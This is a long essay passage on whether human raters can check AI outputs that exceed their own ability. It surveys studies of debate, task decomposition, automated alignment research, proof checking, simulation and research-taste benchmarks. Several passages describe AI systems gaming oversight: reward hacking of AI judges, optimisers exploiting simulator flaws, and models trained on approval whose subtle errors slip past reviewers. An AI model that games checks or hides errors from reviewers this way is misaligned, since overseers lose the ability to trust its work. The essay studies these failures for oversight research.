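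A list of possible faults helps only if the rater can tell the real faults from the false ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested nine kinds of assistance for people checking facts in AI-written sentences. The most informative results come from 280 sentences about which the AI assistant was unsure. The assistant was right on 60.5 percent of them, less often than the raters' own majority verdict.

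When raters saw only the assistant's search results and quoted evidence, and not its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent in cases where the verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0 percent with the evidence and 61.5 percent without it, a difference that could be chance. Also showing raters the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to around 85 percent where the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. Raters in the MIT Solve experiment also followed the AI's verdicts.

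After the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the full explanation with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate. The raters were online workers, and the "known" answers came from more careful human raters, so the experiment can't show what happens beyond the ability of the best people available. It does show that voting works when errors are mostly noise, since a majority vote raised unaided accuracy across all 1,918 sentences from 75.1 to 80.6 percent.

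Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence, human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the AI's 37.7. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. This suggests that people had mostly learned to copy the AI's good answers rather than to spot its bad ones.

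### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less able judge picks the winner. Its supporters hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who could never find a flaw herself can recognise it once an opponent points it out.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the judges were not experts. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was right half the time, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

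The improvement is probably real, but the final accuracy is unimpressive. The debate percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct judgements out of 92, and the second score is close enough to half to be luck. The debate group also started well below chance, which left it more room to improve. Combining judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3 percent accuracy, while a discussion among judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

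Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven brought no significant gain. In panels of copies of one model, outvoted judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The reverse was true in panels of different models.

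Other experiments suggest when debate helps. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. When a single adviser contradicted judges with mainstream views, their accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent. But a one-round debate didn't help when Jain and colleagues tried it on their difficult sentences, where the assistant knew less than the raters. Debate seems to need debaters who know more than the judge, as they would when outputs are better than the raters.

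Developers can also train on the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a model trained this way exploited flaws in its AI judge less than one trained on ordinary AI feedback. A judge can still be too lenient. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70 percent of the judge's errors were endorsements of wrong answers.

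### Splitting the judgement into parts

Raters may be able to judge the parts of an output even when the whole is beyond them. Xu and colleagues had a model split each question into about nine smaller ones, answer those it was confident about, pass the rest to people and then combine the answers. This method was more accurate than unaided people by 25 points on questions about long passages, 18 on very hard academic questions and 10 on factual searches, but less accurate by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. The study used 122 questions from eight datasets, so each of these figures rests on about 15 questions. People answered only 0.5 percent of the parts for the long passages, so most of the 25-point gain must have come from the model.

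Splitting the task into smaller questions did not help detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the model produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Splitting a task well requires knowing where the difficulty lies, which is often what the rater couldn't say.

### The argument about errors that go unseen

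In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute apply these worries to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They consider a plan in which AI agents do the research used to decide whether the next, more capable AI is safe. They assume that the agents aren't deliberately sabotaging the work.

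1. Judging whether the next system is safe includes tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding how much a test of honesty on a weak model reveals about a strong one.
2. Agents trained on human judgements of such tasks will make mistakes that people tend to approve.
3. Reviewers share the flaws that produced the mistakes, so they will miss many of them.
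4. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. Here, an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

A task can be easy to judge even without clear criteria. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of seeing whether a photograph contains a bus, which people do well without being able to say how. They are therefore concerned about recognition failures that all the reviewers share, rather than explanation failures in themselves.

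They expect AI research to be harder to check than human research because agents make mistakes unlike human ones, produce more work than people can read carefully, and may use arguments nobody can follow. Training for approval also concentrates errors where reviewers are weakest. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 errors include 90 obvious ones, which reviewers catch 90 percent of the time, and 10 subtle ones, which they catch 10 percent of the time. The first review catches 82. Half of the remaining 18 are subtle, and a second review by similar people catches only 9. Filtering therefore leaves fewer errors, but those that remain are harder to find. The number of errors would grow only if training also created new subtle ones.

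Even correct papers can together support a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a paper is certain to report a favourable result if a system is safe, and has a 50 percent chance of doing so if it isn't. Ten independent favourable papers then multiply the odds of safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But if there is a 10 percent chance that a shared assumption is false, and its being false would make all ten papers favourable whether or not the system is safe, the multiplier falls to 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,024), or about 10. Bowkis and colleagues think existing schemes for debate and decomposition have no good way to handle this, because those schemes assume that the judgements on the parts are easy to recombine.

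Carlsmith (2025) is less pessimistic, arguing in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects more trouble with conceptual work, which people check mainly by thinking about it. One reader replies that progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, whereas progress in alignment can be measured only by fallible human judgement.

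Experimental evidence supports optimism about the easier part. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. They used benchmarks rather than reviewers to determine which methods worked. Experienced researchers also supplied ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because they could revise their methods and the researchers couldn't. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning about hard-to-supervise tasks and present their own problem as a safer one to automate.

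The disagreement is largely about how much of the important work resembles a benchmark, which nobody has measured. Training models on easier tasks and hoping the skill carries over does not yet solve this problem. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision, and none did reliably well on all three of their challenges.

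### Is judging easier than producing?

One objection is that people can often judge work they couldn't produce themselves. Diners who can't cook can tell a good meal from a bad one, and anyone can check a completed sudoku that would have taken them an hour to solve. If recognising quality is easier than producing it, outputs could be far better than anything the raters could make and still be within the range they can judge.

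The objection holds for many tasks. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) lists false claims that are easy to catch because they break a rule of syntax or arithmetic, or contradict a cited source, a formal specification or a well-indexed fact. In each case, the rater compares the output with something fixed. The paper also stresses that checking is not easier in general.

Omissions are a clear exception. To notice that a paper lacks a necessary control experiment, a reviewer must work out for herself what the paper should contain, which is much of the work of designing the study. That may be why the AI reviewers in Litvak's test missed only omissions when they pooled their results.

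Raters also have difficulty comparing an output with alternatives they have not seen. A spectator can see who won a game of Go, but to know that a move was the best available, she must also know what the other moves would have led to. Judging AlphaGo's move 37 properly took the same kind of search as finding it. A funder faces the same difficulty in deciding whether a research proposal is the best use of the money.

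The producer's skill also affects how easily errors are caught. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had AI models check solutions from weaker and stronger models. The checkers accepted correct solutions at a high rate throughout, but they missed more errors in the stronger models' solutions. A weak model's self-contradictions are easy to spot, whereas a strong model makes an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasons consistently from it. A checker's success with weak work is therefore little evidence that it can judge strong work, even on the same problems.

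Checking gets even harder if the system producing the answers is optimized to pass the check. *Odds Law* (2026) argues that a checker that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones well on average may fail against a system that searches for wrong answers the checker will accept. Sound formal proof checkers are an exception because they never accept an invalid proof, however the system found it. Human raters offer no such guarantee, and even an excellent record on ordinary outputs may not predict how well a rater will judge outputs from a model trained to get high ratings from her.

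## Checking an output without explaining it

A proof checker can verify a proof that nobody understands, so a mathematician can be certain that a result is correct without knowing why it is true. Few fields have a test that strong, but simulations, experiments, later results and even teaching can partly replace a rater's explanation. Each still leaves something for raters to judge.

### The Jacobian counterexample

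On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he had found a counterexample with Anthropic's language model Fable 5.

The conjecture is about maps that use only polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map is reversible close to that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so two different inputs never give the same output.

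The counterexample has three inputs, x, y and z. With u standing for 1 + xy, its three outputs are:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The first half of the check needs only arithmetic with fractions. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives u = 1 and the output (−1/4, 0, 0). The input (1, −3/2, 13/2) gives u = −1/2, and its three outputs are −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Two different inputs give the same output, so the map has no inverse. The second half is calculating the determinant, which takes more algebra but no insight. The determinant is −2 everywhere.

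Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with Isabelle, a proof-checking program. Its correctness was settled almost at once. Their entry has the same date as the announcement, and they note that checks in Lean, another such program, also appeared that day.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the determinant could have had more than a thousand terms besides the constant one, and that all of them cancel out. (His formula gives 1,329, though the post prints 1,299.) Three general polynomials of the same degree as those in the map have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, so the cancellation looks like a huge coincidence to anyone who only does the algebra. Mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, and Tao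 rewrote it in more elementary terms.

His version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Most cubics have three different linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so the same cubic comes from three different pairs. But suppose the linear polynomial and the quadratic have no root in common, and a fixed rule sets their relative scale. A small change to the pair then moves each root only a little, so we can still tell from the cubic which root belonged to which polynomial. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not overall, which the conjecture ruled out.

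The remaining step is to show that a suitable three-dimensional slice of the set of pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional complex space. Tao proves this by calculation for one type of slice, but writes that he lacks "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this miracle". In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen (2026) instead explain why certain combinations of variables appear in the map, but leave their coefficients as an open problem.

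The counterexample was already correct before this later work, but an explanation helps people use a result elsewhere. The physicist Mario Krenn told Scientific American that when his group understood a solution from an earlier AI system, they could generalise it immediately. The Jacobian conjecture is still open in two dimensions, and checking only the determinant gives a reader no way to guess whether a similar trick could work there.

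An explanation may exist even when a rater can't give one. *Explaining computational phenomena* (Christiano, 2026) presents a formal version of the conjecture that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Christiano also argues from the history of mathematics that people might be able to find such explanations efficiently. If he is right, failures to explain in mathematics are temporary, but that doesn't help a rater who has to submit a rating today.

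### What a proof checker leaves to people

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a formal version for Lean, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*. The result implies that even slightly beating the standard approximate methods for many optimisation problems is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

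Lean can confirm that each step of such a proof follows from the last. A person still has to read the formal definitions and check that the theorem in the file is the one people care about, but this is far less work than reading the proof. Lean can't assess whether a construction is new or will be useful elsewhere, so we depend on people like Moshkovitz for that.

People also have to judge whether a result is important. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the theorist Yuen (2026) reacts to an earlier batch of OpenAI results. He hadn't heard of the Jacobian conjecture until it was settled, but he felt the importance of the new results "in my bones". One of them was on a subject he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. A proof checker would treat these results and the Jacobian result identically. Yuen's reaction is a tacit judgement, and no calculation could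 replace it, because a result's importance to a field depends partly on what people in the field want to know. Agreement among experts is therefore better evidence of importance than of correctness.

A correct result may also leave much room for improvement. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model and reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

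### Detectors that exist only in simulation

For some designs, a simulator can estimate performance before anyone understands how the design works. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari did this for instruments like LIGO in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in Physical Review X in 2025). LIGO detects gravitational waves by sending laser light back and forth along two perpendicular four-kilometre arms and measuring tiny changes in their length.

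Their program, Urania, starts with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so the program can change the layout just by adjusting numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of them. An established simulator calculates the sensitivity of each design, and Urania keeps adjusting the numbers to improve it. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, it had found 50 designs that beat the human one. (The paper's own breakdown by purpose adds up to 59.)

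The human design was LIGO Voyager, a plan for a next-generation detector. Krenn and colleagues first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each purpose, so a new design could outperform it only by having a better layout. The best design for observing the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 (4.1³) times the volume of space, so it should detect about 69 times as many mergers. For supernovae, sensitivity improved by an average factor of 1.6, which would raise the expected number of detections by a factor of 3.8.

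Rana Adhikari, who led the team that optimised LIGO in the mid-2000s, told Quanta Magazine that the AI's first designs "were really not comprehensible by people" (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*). Even after the team tidied them up, he said, he would have called such a design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. It took months to work out that the program had added a three-kilometre ring where light circulates before reaching the detector. The ring probably reduces quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

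The paper explains three designs in detail. The physicists had to give up half of the neutron-star design's sensitivity to get a version simple enough to explain, so the explanation covers a weaker instrument than the one Urania found.

An optimiser can exploit flaws in a simulation. Urania scored each design at 100 frequencies. With fewer, it produced designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly the frequencies it checked. The score also left out thermal noise in the mirror coatings at first, and the designs with short cavities turned out to have far too much of it. The team had to optimise the simplified designs again, with a minimum length of five metres instead of ten centimetres. In both cases, bad designs scored highly, and physicists noticed because they knew what to look for.

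Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page from Adhikari's group, says that nobody has built any of the designs and suggests testing the key physics of one with a tabletop prototype. It also lists effects the model omits, such as vibration in the mirrors' suspensions, changes in gravity as nearby ground moves, and alignment errors, and says that including them may change which designs are best. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 percent more sensitive if its builders had known what the AI found, a much smaller improvement than the simulated gains.

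A related design has passed a physical test. Krenn's group used different software to look for a way to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted. Krenn said he "was convinced that it must be wrong." A separate mathematical analysis showed that the design should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it did. Krenn, one of the people best qualified to judge the design, at first failed to recognize that it was correct, but the analysis and the experiment showed that it was without anyone having to persuade him.

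Krenn and colleagues think their approach could succeed wherever there are a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a precise objective. Speed is becoming less of a constraint. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) describes a neural network that imitates the slow simulator. An optimiser could exploit the network's mistakes too, so it would be wise to run the winning designs through the original simulator. Most research proposals have neither a reliable simulator nor a precise objective. No simulator can predict whether an idea in sociology, for example, will succeed.

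### Scoring a choice by what it leads to

Researchers often rely on intuition to decide which experiment to run next, and they call skill at such decisions research taste. *TasteVal* measures part of this skill without asking for anyone's opinion of the decisions.

The test consists of eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test chooses an experiment. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs it and reports the result, and the model then chooses the next one. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, an AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. The developers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard.

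Taste is then measured as a ratio, so if the expert needs 20 chip-hours of experiments to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the model has twice the expert's taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the experts' taste, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per run. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead is probably real but could be small. The model's explanations don't affect the ratio, so it would get full credit for choosing good experiments even if nobody could follow its reasons.

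The choice of ratio greatly affects how fast AI seems to be improving. By this measure, the best models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025. By their final scores, they have been doubling every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Both rates can be correct if extra computing raises the score very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert scores 50 after 10 hours of computing and 55 after 40. A model that scores 55 after 10 hours has scored 10% higher than the expert did with the same computing, and has reached 55 with a quarter of the computing the expert needed.

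*TasteVal* leaves out the choice of problem, although its own definition of taste includes it. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* separates strategic taste, which is choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. A model can be better at one than the other. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. There is no score to optimize when choosing a question, so it is hard to see how a test like *TasteVal* could cover that choice.

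### Citations and other stand-ins

One way to check an output without explaining it is to look at what the rest of the field did. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* introduces TastyBench, a test that uses citation velocity, or how quickly a paper gathers citations, as a proxy for good taste. The post's title doesn't necessarily conflict with the *TasteVal* result, because the two tests measure different things.

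Citations have the advantage of accumulating without anyone being asked for a rating. But each one is still another researcher's choice, and it may reflect the authors' fame, the size of the field or a wish to criticise the paper. Citations also come after the work is done, so they depend on good execution as well as a good idea. Some of what drives them appears superficial. In the data that Spangher and colleagues collected, simple programs predicted citations much better than they predicted prizes.

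How quickly an output gains recognition is a poor measure of its quality for the outputs that are hardest to explain. Highly novel papers tend to gather citations late, and largely from other fields. If the count stops early, a paper with 20 citations in its first year and none afterwards ranks above one with two in its first year and 200 in its tenth.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and scored the proposals by how closely they matched what the same research communities published in 2026. The models did well on broad directions but much worse on concrete approaches. This is a fair test of whether a model can anticipate a field, but it is a flawed test of quality because a brilliant proposal that nobody else was about to make gets a low score. AlphaGo's move 37 would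 have scored low on a similar test, since experts failed to predict it.

### A judge who knows how the story ended

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that falls between measuring an outcome and collecting a rating. It used real working sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers investigated open-ended problems with Claude. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which had access to the rest of the session, then judged whether the human's step or the AI's was better.

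Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64 percent of the time. Each figure is based on 129 moments, so it could be off by eight or nine points in either direction.

The judge knew how the human's path ended, which an ordinary rater would not, but nobody ran the AI's suggestion, so the judge had to imagine where it would have led. The judge could also share tastes and mistakes with the models it was judging. The human was at a disadvantage too, because Anthropic had chosen moments when the human's choice was known to be poor. The company says this isn't a like-for-like comparison.

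To check the judge for bias, Anthropic also ran the test on another 127 moments, when the human's next step had been strong, and reported the result in a footnote. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time, so it wasn't simply favouring AI output. If a researcher's day had equal numbers of good and bad moments, averaging this figure with the headline figure would give the AI a preference rate of about 42 percent. Nobody knows the real mix, and the 20 percent covers several models rather than just the best one, but the calculation shows how much the headline figure depends on which moments are tested.

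### Teaching as a test of an explanation

An explanation that someone comes up with after the event may not be any good. One test is whether people who learn from it make better decisions in cases they haven't seen.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess better than any human. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that went with particular plans, and called these patterns concepts. They kept a concept only if it helped another AI system choose AlphaZero's moves and if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games. They then found chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

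Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, took part in three phases. First they solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and its calculations. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
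| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages come from small numbers of puzzles. The first three grandmasters had 12 puzzles in each set and the fourth had 16. Together they improved from 13 to 24 correct out of 52. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle.

All four players had the lesson, so we can't tell how much they would have improved without it. They may have got used to a strange kind of puzzle, or realised that the obvious move was usually wrong. The second set may also have been easier, since Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. The chick-sexing experiment was stronger here because some of its novices got no instructions.

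"Correct" here means matching AlphaZero's move. That standard is sensible because AlphaZero is much stronger than the players, but it measures how well they imitated the program. In their comments after the lesson, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, which counted as wrong. The scores therefore don't show that they could now find the move but didn't yet trust it.

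In one puzzle, a grandmaster immediately put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn leaves a weakness near Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible later. When the grandmaster saw this, he called it clever and could explain what the provocation achieved. He solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

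The lesson contained moves but no reasons. Schut and colleagues relied on the players to generalise from examples, much as trainee chick sexers learned from birds and corrections. Successful teaching therefore shows that people can acquire some of the machine's knowledge, but not that they can put it into words. It also does not show whether a particular move in the original games was good.

### Making authors explain

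Mathematical conferences now face papers that their own authors can't explain. *Explaining the New Policies* describes the response of STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC's organisers say that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. They worry about the number of papers, their quality, and talks by speakers who can't answer basic questions.

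For STOC 2027, each paper needs a video in which an author appears on screen and explains the work. The *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the results, the main ideas of the proofs and how the authors overcame the difficulties. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk, and the video may not correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof.

Reviewers mainly judge the paper and don't have to watch the video, but they may reject even a technically strong paper just because the talk is poor. That makes sense for a conference, which exists partly so that people can learn from one another. But it would be a bad way to measure the quality of results, because a counterexample like the one to the Jacobian conjecture is correct even if the person who found it can't explain it.

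The rule may not even measure understanding very well. An author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. Answering questions live would be a harder test but would take more of the reviewers' time, which is already short. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Watching every 25-minute video once would take nearly 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members.

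The organisers call their policies experiments. Authors will hear the decisions in February 2027, so nobody knows yet whether papers with poor talks are more often wrong or shallow. The committee could find out by having some reviewers judge the papers without the videos, and later comparing the quality of the talks with the errors found in the papers.

### Mixing in outputs with known outcomes

Panels that rate research ideas or policy documents usually have no proof checker, simulator or quick experiment. They can still test their raters by mixing in some outputs whose outcomes only the organisers know. Anthropic's footnote and Litvak's test with planted errors are small versions of this. The set needs failures as well as successes, because a rater who approves of everything will get every success right.

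The organisers should report accuracy separately for familiar and unfamiliar outputs. They need to classify the outputs beforehand, without relying on the raters' feelings. For example, a model trained on past human work could estimate how likely a person would be to produce each output.

This invented example has 100 familiar outputs and 100 unfamiliar ones, and half of each group is good. The last column shows the chance, calculated with Bayes' rule, that an output the panel approves is good if only one in five of the outputs it normally sees is good.

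| Known outputs | Good ones approved | Bad ones approved | Accuracy | Chance that an approved output is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 10% | 90% | 69% |
| Unfamiliar | 60% | 40% | 60% | 27% |
| All | 75% | 25% | 75% | 43% |

A panel that published only the bottom row would seem fairly competent. But its approval is strong evidence only for familiar outputs. When it approves an unfamiliar one, the chance that the output is good rises only from 20 to 27 percent. Even 100 unfamiliar outputs are barely enough to test whether the panel does better than chance. If it rates 60 percent of them correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50 to 69 percent, so it might be guessing.

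Finding enough suitable outputs is the main practical difficulty. For research ideas, the organisers could use unpublished results, or pairs of methods from papers too recent for the raters to have read. If AI systems help rate the outputs, the outcomes must also be missing from their training data.

The larger worry is that the panel's accuracy on these outputs may not carry over to the newest ones. Outputs with known outcomes have already been tested, so the set will contain too many that are cheap and quick to test. They will also be older than the outputs the panel most wants to judge. Experts learn from strange outputs that turn out well, and what was unfamiliar two years ago may now be in the textbooks. A newer AI system may also make subtler mistakes, or may have learned from raters' approval how to appeal to them, and outputs from older systems won't show how well the panel handles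 either.

The organisers can find out how fast the panel's accuracy changes by keeping its ratings of today's outputs and recording the outcomes as they arrive. If the panel judged 70 percent of unfamiliar outputs from 2024 systems correctly and 60 percent of those from 2025 systems, it shouldn't assume that the figure for this year's is still 60 percent.
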